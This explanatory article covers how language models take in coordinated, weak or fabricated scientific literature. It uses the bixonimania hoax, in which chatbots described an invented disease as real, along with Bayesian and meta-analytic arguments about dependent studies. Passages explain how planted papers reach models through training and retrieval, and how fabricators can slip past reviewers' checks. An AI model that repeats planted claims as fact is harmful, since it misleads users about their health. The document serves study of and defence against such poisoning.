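# How language models should weigh a literature flooded with coordinated low-quality studies

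## How scientific papers reach a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot run on these models. Much of the information they give about medicine, diet or physics comes from scientific papers, or from web pages that repeat those papers. Ordinarily, many papers in support of a claim count in its favour, because researchers who work separately on a question tend to reach the same answer if it is right. But a single company can pay for 40 papers, and a single person can fabricate them. Studying how models treat such a literature, and how they should, draws on statistics and the history of industry-funded research as much as on computer science.

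### Bixonimania

In early 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. She wanted to show her students how a loose mention online could turn into a disease that chatbots describe. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two reports on a preprint server, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 26 April under the names Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. It presents an image-recognition system that detects the condition from pink eyelids with 92% accuracy. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, followed on 6 May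 and describes a randomised trial in which volunteers spent up to 12 hours a day under a blue lamp for four weeks.

Both preprints are full of jokes that point to a hoax. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and his university does not exist. The results section of the first preprint contains the words "this entire paper is made up", and the second describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals". The listed funder is the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, and one of the listed laboratories is aboard the USS Enterprise. Other signs take some expertise to notice. The trial sorts its volunteers into Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the scale runs from I to VI. Both preprints also place blue light at 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green through red. The reference lists include papers on bixonimania dated 2022 and 2023, before the name existed, so the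 condition appeared to have an older literature.

The location of the admissions also mattered. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), the first preprint, has none on its abstract page. The page describes a rare disorder that affects roughly 1 in 90,000 people, so anyone who stopped there, or any program that collected only abstracts, would have found what looked like ordinary research.

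Chatbots began repeating claims about bixonimania, an invented disease, in April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms fitted. Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, reports that the AI search engine Perplexity repeated the claims too. Perplexity told one user that 90,000 people worldwide had the disorder, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on the nursing site Nurse.org. That number very probably comes from the first preprint, which gave a rate of 1 in 90,000. In a world of about 8.1 billion people, that rate gives 90,000 patients. As late as March 2026, Tangermann reports, ChatGPT dismissed the condition as probably made up and then, a few days later, described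 it as real.

The invented disease also appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, Cureus. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes at a hospital in Haryana, India, and found that those with more severe darkening spent more hours in front of screens. In discussing that finding, the paper described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the complaint, linked to blue light, and cited the second preprint, whose full title ends in "an RCT with an r-BS design". Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives as reasons three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and a resulting loss of confidence in the work. The authors disagreed with the decision. How the reference got into the article remains unexplained.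 Eleven days after the retraction, the preprint server replaced the second preprint, which had been online for almost two years, with a notice headed *Withdrawn*.

### Three routes into a model

Papers can reach a model through pretraining, fine-tuning or retrieval.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers collect a huge body of text, much of it from the open web, and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model works through this text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually comes next more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can correctly continue a sentence about the causes of scurvy because most such sentences in its training text are correct.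 The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. If a training text says that bixonimania is caused by blue light, the adjustment makes "blue light" a more probable continuation of "bixonimania is caused by", just as a text on scurvy makes "vitamin C deficiency" more probable.

In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of texts they choose. A company adapting a model for clinics might use journal abstracts, or questions and answers that doctors have written from them. A bad paper's claims enter the training data if someone selects the paper or relies on it when writing these texts. Researchers also use fine-tuning to plant false claims in models and measure the effects.

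Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. When the user asks a question, the chatbot runs a search and adds the documents it finds to the model's context, and the model uses them to write its answer. The Reuters Institute, in a study of chatbots and news, makes the same distinction between models that train on old web data and chatbots that fetch pages in real time. A page published in the morning can shape an answer that afternoon through retrieval, and stops doing so once the page is gone. The same page takes months to have any effect through pretraining, and taking it down does not remove it from a model that has already trained on it.

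It is not known how bixonimania reached language models. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström points to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2007 and whose archive is used to train many models. She also mentions that chatbots take in live information from the internet. The dates make pretraining an unlikely explanation for the first answers, and live search a much better one. The first preprint appeared on 26 April 2024, so an answer from that April could follow it by four days at most. The blog posts were online earlier, since the preprint's reference list gives 30 March as the access date for a Medium page, but even a month is very little time for a company to collect text, train a model on it and release the result.

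Some answers may have needed no source at all. A model asked about an unfamiliar disease will sometimes answer as if the disease were real, and Copilot could have produced its remark about an intriguing and rare condition from the name alone. Gemini's answer included the invented cause, blue light, so it is harder to explain this way unless the user's question had already mentioned blue light. By 2026 all of these explanations were possible, including training. Asking one model the same questions with web search on and then off would have helped considerably to distinguish them, but Osmanovic Thunström describes no such comparison in the interview.

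### Claims with no competing literature

Osmanovic Thunström had expected her handful of mentions of bixonimania to be too few to matter. They were enough partly because nobody else had written about it.

As a simplified case of next-token prediction, suppose that a phrase occurs many times in the training text, that a share *q* of the passages continue it with a false claim, and that the rest continue it with a denial. The model gives the false claim probability *p*. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the continuation that occurred, so the average penalty is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If four texts assert the claim and none denies it, *q* is 1, but if 1,000 others deny it, *q* is about 0.4%, and a hoaxer who wanted even odds would have to write 996 more texts asserting it. Real models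 carry over what they learn from one phrasing to another instead of keeping a separate tally for each sentence, so the formula shows only the direction in which training pushes *p*.

Retrieval has a similar weakness. In the spring of 2024, a search for "bixonimania" could return only pages that used the word, and the people running the hoax had put it there. A search for sore, pink eyelids returns many pages on conjunctivitis and allergies. Osmanovic Thunström's experience fits this. When she described symptoms without naming the disease, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other kinds of pigmentation. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light. She gives no counts, so this is an anecdote, though a plausible one.

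A dermatologist could also have noticed what was missing. A disorder with 90,000 patients should have led to case reports, textbook entries and probably a patients' association. Next-token training does not penalize a claim when the documents that should accompany it are missing.

Language models can also repeat bad medicine that nobody planted. *Large Language Models Propagate Race Based Medicine*, a study of commercial chatbots, found that they repeated debunked ideas about racial differences in the body. Those ideas had defenders in real medical writing for a long time, and there is also a large literature against them, so they are closer than bixonimania to the cases that matter most.

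### The growth of the literature

Two preprints were a small effort, but writing many more has become easy. arXiv, the preprint server that physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists use, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026) gave these figures in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, which announced that arXiv would limit submitters to two papers a month from 1 October 2026. She explained that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and moderators could hold back the few people who far exceeded it, but that with AI tools nobody knows where that limit is now. She called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out good practice. The September submissions alone had produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

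闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that a rejected paper still uses up one of the two places. 闻乐 also reports that arXiv complained of thin papers and of "salami" papers, made by slicing one piece of research into several. Submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category had grown more than sixfold in two years, while other categories roughly doubled. The cap applies only to the person who submits, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. The cap did not reduce the total in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 new papers in October.

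These submission counts are a poor measure of quality. arXiv allows authors to use AI as a research tool, and some of the increase must be good work that people finished sooner. But salami papers directly affect how evidence is weighed, because a reader who counts titles will mistake one study for five.

### Four kinds of literature, and an example

*Agreeing* studies report the same conclusion, whatever the reason. A *weak* study's design or conduct leaves its result open to serious error, for example because it has too few patients or no control group. A *fabricated* study reports data that nobody collected. A *coordinated* literature consists of agreeing studies that one party produced, paid for or selected to support a claim.

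Coordinated studies agree by definition, but otherwise none of these properties implies another. Three careful trials by unconnected teams may agree because the treatment works. Small, uncontrolled studies are weak even if their authors are honest and their results disagree; Banchhor and colleagues themselves listed the lack of a control group among their study's limitations. If a manufacturer pays for a series of excellent trials of a good drug, the trials are coordinated but neither weak nor fabricated. Fabricated studies are often not meant to promote a particular conclusion. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* describes a case report about a man with his heart in his abdomen, which its authors had copied from an April Fools' joke. Paper mills mass-produce fabricated or template-written papers and sell authorship to customers who want a publication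 and may not care what it concludes. A fabricated study also need not look weak, since inventing a randomised trial takes no more work than inventing a survey.

The bixonimania preprints were fabricated and coordinated, and they agreed with each other. They also had a single *origin*, meaning the dataset, laboratory, sponsor or fabricator that a paper's evidence for a claim comes from. The Cureus article was written by real doctors and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but it added no evidence for the disease because its one sentence on bixonimania relied on the second preprint.

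Most disputed claims have evidence on both sides. Suppose that 40 weak papers, all traceable to one origin, conclude that a food supplement lowers blood pressure. Three sound trials, each with its own team, patients and funding, find that it has no effect. The claim then has the support of 40 of the 43 papers (93%) but only one of the four independent origins, even before anyone considers quality.

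Experiments can show how a language model treats these 43 papers, but not how it should treat them. The results may vary between models and may depend on whether a model trained on the papers or only retrieved them. A model might side with the three trials only because they appeared in better-known journals, which would be the right answer for a poor reason. A rule to distrust any large body of agreeing papers would fail when the papers are sound, because it would treat 40 good papers from 40 separate teams the same as 40 weak ones from a single origin.

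## What agreement between studies is worth

How far a result should move a reader depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a trial of the blood-pressure supplement comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the supplement works and 0.2 if it doesn't. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a negative result has a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. A result with a ratio of 1 is equally probable either way, so it gives no reason to change one's mind.

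Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. A reader who starts at even odds and sees a positive trial with a likelihood ratio of 4 gets to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second positive trial would raise the odds to 16 to 1, about 94%, only if its ratio is still 4 once the reader knows the first result. This requires the two studies to be *independent given the truth*. If the supplement works, the first result must not change the probability of the second, and the same must hold if it doesn't work.

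The words "given the truth" are needed because good studies of one question are never independent in the ordinary sense. In *Belief Dependence*, a philosophical paper on combining opinions, Barnett points out that two people who each answer five-sixths of the same yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on at least two-thirds of them, simply because both are accurate. Dependence between two studies weakens their evidence only when it makes them err together.

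In the example of the 43 papers, a reader who starts at even odds and multiplies all the ratios as if every paper were independent gets 4⁴⁰ × (1/4)³ = 4³⁷, or odds of about 2 × 10²² to 1 that the supplement works. But if the 40 weak papers all report the same dataset, the first paper's result determines the other 39 whether or not the supplement works, so each of those 39 has a ratio of 1. The 40 papers together then have a ratio of 4, the three trials have a ratio of 1/64, and the product is 1/16, which gives the reader a probability of about 6% that the supplement works. Even this calculation gives the weak papers too much weight, because it treats their one dataset as being as informative as a sound trial.

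### The effective number of studies

Related studies usually fall between copies and independent trials. Two teams may measure different patients with the same faulty monitor, or analyse the same patients by different methods. The *effective number of studies* is the number of fully independent studies that would provide as much information as the related ones.

Suppose that each of *n* studies estimates the effect with an error of variance *v*, and that the errors of any two studies have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the sum of the estimates is *nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*, because each study contributes its own variance and each ordered pair contributes a covariance of *rv*. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average, *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *k* independent studies has a variance of *v*/*k*, and the two variances are equal when

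*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Forty studies count as 40 independent studies if *r* is 0 and as one if *r* is 1. In between, the number falls quickly, to about 8 at *r* = 0.1 and about 2 at *r* = 0.5. It cannot exceed 1/*r*, so even 400 papers with a correlation of 0.5 would count as only about two. If every study is equally precise, the 40 papers count for less than the three independent trials once *r* passes about 0.32. It is hard to estimate *r* from a single literature because *r* is the correlation between the studies' errors, and measuring an error requires knowing the true effect.

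Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, models several reports that draw on one document. The document has an error with variance σ², and each report adds an error in reading it, with variance ν². The correlation *r* between the reports' errors is then σ²/(σ² + ν²), the share of a report's error variance that comes from the document. Averaging more reports reduces the effect of the reading errors but not of the document's error. The formula is exact only when the errors follow a normal distribution, with equal variances and equal correlations. The paper's title refers to Sybil attacks, in which one participant in a network poses as many.

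Bara simulated 16 reports drawn from 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 origins, with 60,000 runs for each number of origins. The document errors and reading errors had equal variance, so *r* was 0.5 for reports with the same origin. By the formula, the 16 reports are worth about 1.9 independent reports when they share one origin, 3.6 with two origins, 6.4 with four, 10.7 with eight and 16 with sixteen. A method that ignores origins treats them as 16 independent reports in every case. With a single origin, its 95% intervals contained the true value in only 52% of runs. The intervals from a method that was given the origins still contained it in 95%.

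The simulation agrees with the algebra because Bara built the dependence into it. In a second experiment, a small language model read memos about the revenue of 300 invented companies. Each memo's figures added up to a total that differed from the true revenue by a random error. When all 16 reports on a company came from one memo, the 95% interval contained the true revenue for 40% of companies under the method that ignored where the reports came from, and for 86% under the method that allowed for it. With 16 separate memos, both methods reached 93%. The second method reached only 86% with a single memo because the model tended to make the same mistake each time it read that memo, with a correlation of about 0.72 between its reading errors. Once Bara allowed for this as well, coverage rose to about 95%.

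These memos were wrong by accident, as often too high as too low. A sponsor's errors favor the result the sponsor wants. Counting 40 sponsored papers as two reduces their weight but doesn't remove that bias.

Both corrections also depend on knowing the reports' origins, and Bara proves that the reports alone cannot always reveal them. Suppose two sources that are each right 70% of the time give identical reports. The claim has a probability of 70% if one report is a copy and about 84.5% if the two are independent, and no rule that uses only the reports can give both answers. Bara also tested a program that grouped reports by the similarity of their explanations, since similar wording can suggest a shared origin. Rewriting the explanations in different vocabulary raised the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while going from one memo to four raised it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from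 zero. The explanations came from fixed templates designed to mislead the program, so the experiment shows that such a method can fail badly, but not how often it would fail on real papers.

### When every study agrees

A reader may have no information about origins beyond a suspicion that somebody arranged the results. Suppose that each honest study is positive with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, as before. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance, the same whether the claim is true or false, that one party guarantees a positive result in every study. If the claim is true, *n* studies are all positive with probability 0.95 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.05. The first term covers honest research and the second covers coordination. The likelihood ratio for *n* unanimous positives is therefore

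(0.95 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.05).

With no chance of coordination, the ratio would be 4ⁿ. The table compares the two, and adds smaller chances of coordination.

| Unanimous positive studies | No coordination (4ⁿ) | 0.1% chance | 1% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 64 | 57 | 29 | 9.3 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 108 | 11.6 | 3.0 |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 12.5 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
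| 40 | about 10²⁴ | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With a 5% chance of coordination, unanimous agreement is the strongest evidence for a claim at three studies and is worth almost nothing at 40. Honest studies sometimes miss a real effect, so even if the claim were true, 40 of them would all come out positive only about once in 7,500 times, whereas coordinated studies always do. For a reader who starts at even odds on the claim, the probability of coordination rises from 5% to 17% after three positive studies, 50% after ten and 99.9% after 40. By then the reader is nearly certain that somebody coordinated the results and is back at even odds on the claim, because coordinated results are not evidence for or against it.

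Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this effect using the example of a Roman pot dug up in Britain. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time. However, 1% of pots come from makers who added the element the test detects, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five positive tests in a row, then falls back towards 50% with further positive tests.

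Gunn and colleagues found the same pattern in police identity parades, using error rates from experiments with eyewitnesses. If 1% of parades are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant whom all 23 judges found guilty. Their calculation gives the rule a statistical justification, though the passage they quote from the Talmud explains it by the court's duty to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

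In the 5% calculation, the ratio can never exceed 1/0.05 = 20, however good the honest studies are, because there is at least a 5% chance that all the studies agree even if the claim is false. How quickly the ratio falls after its peak depends on how often honest studies miss a real effect. If they were positive with probability 0.95 for a true claim and 0.05 for a false one, the ratio would peak at about 17 and still be 3.4 at 40 studies. If they never missed a real effect, it would climb towards 20 and never fall.

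The ratio's final value depends on the assumption that coordination is equally probable whether the claim is true or false. A company may need a campaign more if its product doesn't work. If the chance of coordination were 2% for a true claim and 8% for a false one, 40 unanimous positive results would have a ratio of about 1/4 and count against the claim. With the percentages reversed, the ratio would be about 4. Similarly, if 80% of the doctored pots were British, confidence in a British origin would settle at 80% instead of 50%.

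It is also unrealistic to assume that a sponsor controls every result. Under that assumption, a single negative paper among the 40 would rule out coordination and give a ratio of 4³⁸, which is absurd. Suppose instead that a coordinated study is positive with probability 0.95, whether or not the claim is true. One negative among 40 then leaves the ratio at about 1.1, but 32 positives and 8 negatives, the average outcome of honest studies of a true claim, give a ratio of about 5,100. A literature with some negative results is then far better evidence than one with none, though a sponsor who knew this could publish a few negative papers on purpose.

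The results of sponsored studies may also be biased but still depend partly on whether the claim is true. If the studies are positive with probability 0.95 for a true claim and 0.85 for a false one, and are independent apart from the shared bias, the ratio is about 16 at five studies, 13 at fifteen and 87 at forty. Gunn and colleagues describe the same fall and rise for a doctored pot on which the test is still slightly accurate. Enough biased studies can therefore be informative if someone actually ran them. Fabricated studies never become informative, because their results don't depend on whether the supplement works.

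### Whether an echo adds anything

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about experts. In 2001 Alvin Goldman asked how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and argued against simply siding with the larger group. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate, set out his example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The likelihood ratio for the guru and one follower agreeing on a claim is the guru's own ratio multiplied by

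P(follower agrees | guru believes it, claim true) / P(follower agrees | guru believes it, claim false).

A blind follower agrees with probability 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio for that agreement is 1, and any number of such followers adds no evidence. Goldman concluded that a smaller group can deserve more weight than a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another.

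This holds even if the follower sometimes disobeys. Barnett describes a student, Chad, who rolls a die in a logic exam. If he rolls a six, he writes the opposite of his neighbour Beth's answer, and otherwise he copies it. Chad's answers are often right and don't always match Beth's, but anyone who has seen Beth's answer learns nothing more from his. Similarly, a sponsor adds no evidence by publishing an occasional random failure.

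Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not generally true and gave a qualified defence of giving weight to the number of people who agree. His example, as Alves and Posselt report it, is a weather forecaster with many followers. If the followers are good at judging forecasters, even though they are bad at forecasting, their choice of this one is a reason to trust the forecast. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive for climate science, because even if most climate scientists rely on a few colleagues for a particular result, they are well placed to judge whether those colleagues are competent.

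Coady extends the argument to rumours, which he thinks generally become more credible as they spread, because people tend not to repeat what they find implausible. Alexandra is less convinced by this. A group with shared prejudices will find a false rumour plausible, as Alexandra notes of the medieval blood libel against Jews. Workplace rumours have turned out to be fairly accurate, but people at work have a stake in the truth, often have relevant information, and know which colleagues are unreliable. Whether citations filter out bad papers depends on similar conditions. The Cureus article, for example, cited a bixonimania preprint, but this was no sign that anybody had judged the preprint sound.

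In 2013, Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady. As Barnett describes it, her argument depends on whether a person who relies on someone else does so critically. If Chad double-checks Beth's answer, or at least considers whether she is good at logic, his agreement supports the answer even though he got it from her. If he merely parrots her, his agreement doesn't support it, but Lackey attributes this to his irrationality. On her view, parroting makes him a worse thinker than Beth, so we don't need a separate principle that dependent opinions count for nothing.

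Barnett answers with a case in which nobody is irrational. Millions of people judge a chick's sex by how it struts, and one person judges it by how it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say male and the one person says female, the odds are even, because anyone could have predicted that the millions would agree. Under Barnett's rule, agreement that was certain in advance counts once. The rule applies even when nobody copied anybody, such as when 40 laboratories separately buy the same faulty test kit.

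The rule also explains what is right in the replies to Goldman. Suppose that Chad checks Beth's answer and has a 50% chance of catching a mistake. If he never rejects a correct answer, he agrees with probability 1 when she is right and 0.5 when she is wrong, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2. This is weaker evidence than an independent solution by a good student, but it is still evidence. A team that reanalyses another team's data adds evidence in the same way if it would have published a contrary result, but a review article that copies the conclusion does not.

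Matching results from one source are sometimes stronger evidence than matching results from two. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) summarises a 2003 analysis by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. When nobody knows how reliable a measuring device is, a second device gives a more independent check, but a repeated result from the first makes it less likely that the device is producing noise. Which effect is larger depends on how reliable the device initially seemed.

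Two positive results from one laboratory can be stronger evidence than one from each of two laboratories. Suppose that a laboratory either always gets the right answer or reports positives at random 20% of the time. If each laboratory has a 10% chance of being reliable, two positives from one laboratory have a likelihood ratio of 3.8, while one positive from each of two laboratories gives 2.4. At a 50% chance of reliability the order reverses, and the ratios are 26 for one laboratory and 36 for two. Repetition helps in the first case because random positives are rare. If an unreliable laboratory reported positives 90% of the time, the ratios at a 10% chance of reliability would be only 1.1 for one laboratory and 1.3 for two. A sponsor that always gets the result it wants is an extreme case of such a laboratory, so its consistency is not evidence of reliability.

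Pilditch and colleagues warn that the same correlation can have different causes. Two doctors may agree because they saw the same test results, because they talked to each other or because they trained at the same place, and each cause requires a different calculation. Some dependent reports are more informative than independent ones. The usual Bayesian methods work for a handful of sources, but Pilditch and colleagues argue that the current versions cannot represent a social network in which the sources also talk to one another. Scientists who read, review and cite each other's papers form such a network, so a single figure for *r* is at best an approximation.

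### How people judge repeated sources

People often fail to distinguish independent reports from reports that repeat one source. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) ran four experiments and found that participants were as confident in a conclusion when all the reports relied on one primary source as when each had its own. In one experiment, participants read news articles about a claim, such as whether a new tax policy would help the economy, and the articles cited either different experts or the same expert each time. The effect persisted even when participants had just said that a consensus from independent sources was more believable.

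Later results are mixed. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, by Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, reviews a study in which people were slightly more confident after posts that cited different experts, but only 23% of participants consistently preferred independent sources. In another study, the preference appeared only when experimenters strongly emphasised that the sources were independent.

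Connor Desai and colleagues suspected that three or four reports were too few for people to notice the repetition, so they showed participants up to ten. In their first experiment, 132 people saw one invented social media post for genetically modified crops and one against, then three rounds of three posts in favour. One group's posts each cited a different expert, while the other group's new posts all cited the same one. Confidence rose about equally in both groups after the first round, then kept rising in the group with different experts and levelled off in the group with a single expert. A second experiment, with 146 people and posts against the crops, gave the same pattern.

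The experiments probably overstate how well people distinguish repetition from independent support. Connor Desai and colleagues excluded participants who failed a memory check, including those in the single-expert group who recalled more than two experts' names, so the people most likely to confuse the two were not in the analysis. The posts also covered only one topic, on which most people have no strong opinion. Each post named its expert, whereas papers in a coordinated literature have different authors and journals and may contain nothing that points to their common source.

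In earlier studies that Connor Desai and colleagues describe, some participants wrote that they trusted a repeated source because an expert whom many outlets cited must be especially credible. This is Coady's argument about the forecaster, and it is sound if the outlets chose the expert for being good, but not if they copied one another or someone paid them. Connor Desai and colleagues mention a 2018 study of 45 blogs that denied climate science, 80% of which cited a single blog, Polar Bear Science. Its author had published no original research on the subject, so a reader who took the citations as a sign of expertise would have been wrong.

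## Weak and fabricated studies, and how reviewers discount them

Medical reviewers have formal methods for making the same judgement as the people in these experiments. In a systematic review, they search for every trial of a treatment, assess each one and, if the trials are similar enough, pool the results in a *meta-analysis*. They weight each trial by its precision rather than counting papers for and against. This works well as long as the trials actually took place.

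### Weighting by precision

Suppose trial *i* estimates an effect *y*ᵢ with standard error *s*ᵢ, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate. The simplest kind of meta-analysis gives the trial a weight of *w*ᵢ = 1/*s*ᵢ². The pooled estimate is Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ, and its standard error is 1/√(Σ*w*ᵢ). If the trials are independent, honestly reported, and estimate the same effect, no other weighted average is more precise.

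Quadrupling the number of patients in a study halves its standard error, and so quadruples its weight. A fabricator can do this without recruiting anyone, just by typing a larger number. Reporting half as much variation between patients has the same effect.

In the blood-pressure supplement example, suppose that each of the three sound trials has 144 patients, half of them on the supplement, and that patients' changes in blood pressure have a standard deviation of 12 mmHg. The difference between the two groups has a standard error of 12 × √(2/72) = 2 mmHg. The trials find changes of −1, 0 and +1 mmHg. Someone then publishes an invented trial with 576 patients, a standard error of 1 mmHg and a fall of 6 mmHg. The table shows how the pooled result changes when this trial is added, and when 40 small papers are added instead.

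| Trials in the pool | Weight of the suspect papers | Pooled change in mmHg (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Three sound trials | none | 0.0 (−2.3 to 2.3) |
| Three sound trials and the invented one | 57% | −3.4 (−4.9 to −1.9) |
| The same four trials, random-effects model | 29% | −1.7 (−5.6 to 2.1) |
| Three sound trials and 40 papers of 36 patients each | 77% | −4.6 (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Three sound trials and the 40 papers counted as one | 8% | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.7) |

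The invented trial alone turns a null result into a clear benefit. Many reviewers use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between trials. They estimate the variance between trials, τ², and add it to every *s*ᵢ², which brings the weights closer together. The most common method gives a τ² of about 12 here, which halves the invented trial's share of the weight.

The same model does not protect against the 40 papers. If they all report one dataset, and so the same fall of 6 mmHg, the results as a whole vary so little that the estimate of τ² is zero and the weights do not change. A reviewer who recognised the shared dataset would include it only once, and the effect would almost vanish. The standard formulas do not make this correction because they treat every study as independent.

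### What the reviewers' checks catch

Reviewers begin with *risk of bias*, a structured judgement of how much a trial's design or conduct could have distorted its result. Using RoB 2, a tool from the review organisation Cochrane, they examine randomisation, departures from the assigned treatment, missing outcome data, outcome measurement and selection of the reported result. This catches many weak trials. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a recent meta-analysis, rated eight trials as high-risk, mainly for poor randomisation, failure to conceal which group the next patient would join, or imperfect blinding.

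All of these judgements depend on the report being true. A fabricator who writes that a computer generated the random sequence and a pharmacist kept it in sealed envelopes can get a better rating than an honest team that used sealed envelopes but didn't report them. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, point out that risk-of-bias tools were not designed to detect untrustworthy trials and do not appear to be effective at it.

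GRADE rates the certainty of a whole body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high, and reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, wide confidence intervals, signs of unpublished studies, or patients and treatments that differ from those in question. These rules lower the rating of a weak literature, and the 40 small papers would probably be marked down for risk of bias. But invented trials can raise a rating, since they can be large, well described and in agreement with one another. Cruciani, in *Correction*, describes a review of ivermectin that rated the certainty as low or very low. Those ratings were a sound warning, but they did not single out a suspect trial that had already been withdrawn.

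Reviewers look for missing negative results with a *funnel plot*, which shows each study's effect against its standard error. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, and large ones should lie close to it. If small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, one side of the funnel will be sparse. Egger's test uses regression to check whether the estimates shift as the standard errors grow. It would flag the 40 papers on the supplement, because the small studies report a large fall in blood pressure and the larger ones report none. Such a pattern can also have an innocent cause, such as small trials enrolling sicker patients, and the test has little power with fewer than about ten studies. A fabricator can pass it by inventing trials of various sizes with results scattered evenly around the desired effect.

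INSPECT-SR, the tool that Wilkinson and colleagues developed, starts from the question of whether a trial's reported methods and results are believable at all. They reduced a list of 76 possible checks to 21 through a trial run on Cochrane reviews, two rounds of a survey with more than 130 participants each, and a series of meetings. The checks fall into four domains:

- **Notices after publication (3 checks):** retractions, expressions of concern, and similar notices about the team's other studies.
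- **Conduct and transparency (5 checks):** ethical approval, registration, and whether the team could have recruited the patients and done the work with its stated resources.
- **Text and figures (2 checks):** copied passages, text that doesn't fit the study, and manipulated images.
- **Results (11 checks):** implausible baseline data, dropouts or effects, contradictions between tables and text, and impossible statistics.

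Some checks on results are simple arithmetic. If 20 patients give whole-number pain scores, the mean has to be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported mean of 3.47 is impossible.

Before rating risk of bias, two reviewers work through the checks separately and then compare their answers. They record no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns for each domain. No fixed number of failed checks determines the rating, though a retraction is usually enough for serious concerns. The overall rating is normally at least as severe as the worst domain rating. Reviewers exclude trials with serious concerns, and run the analysis with and without trials that raise only some concerns. First-time users took a median of 45 minutes per trial, so two reviewers would spend a combined total of about 65 hours on the 43 papers. They would also need the full papers, registry entries and retraction records, which a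 program that reads only abstracts does not have.

A competent fabricator could still pass. If a computer generates records for invented patients and all the published figures are calculated from them, the means will be possible and the tables will agree with one another. The fabricator can also register the trial in advance and use an author with no retractions. Wilkinson and colleagues consider whether forgers might use the tool as a guide, and expect it to detect and deter many more fake trials than it helps to create, but they have no data on this and call for research. They are also developing a version for reviewers who have the individual patient records, which are harder to invent convincingly than summary tables. The tool does not cover conflicts of interest, so genuine trials that a sponsor selected for their results would also pass.

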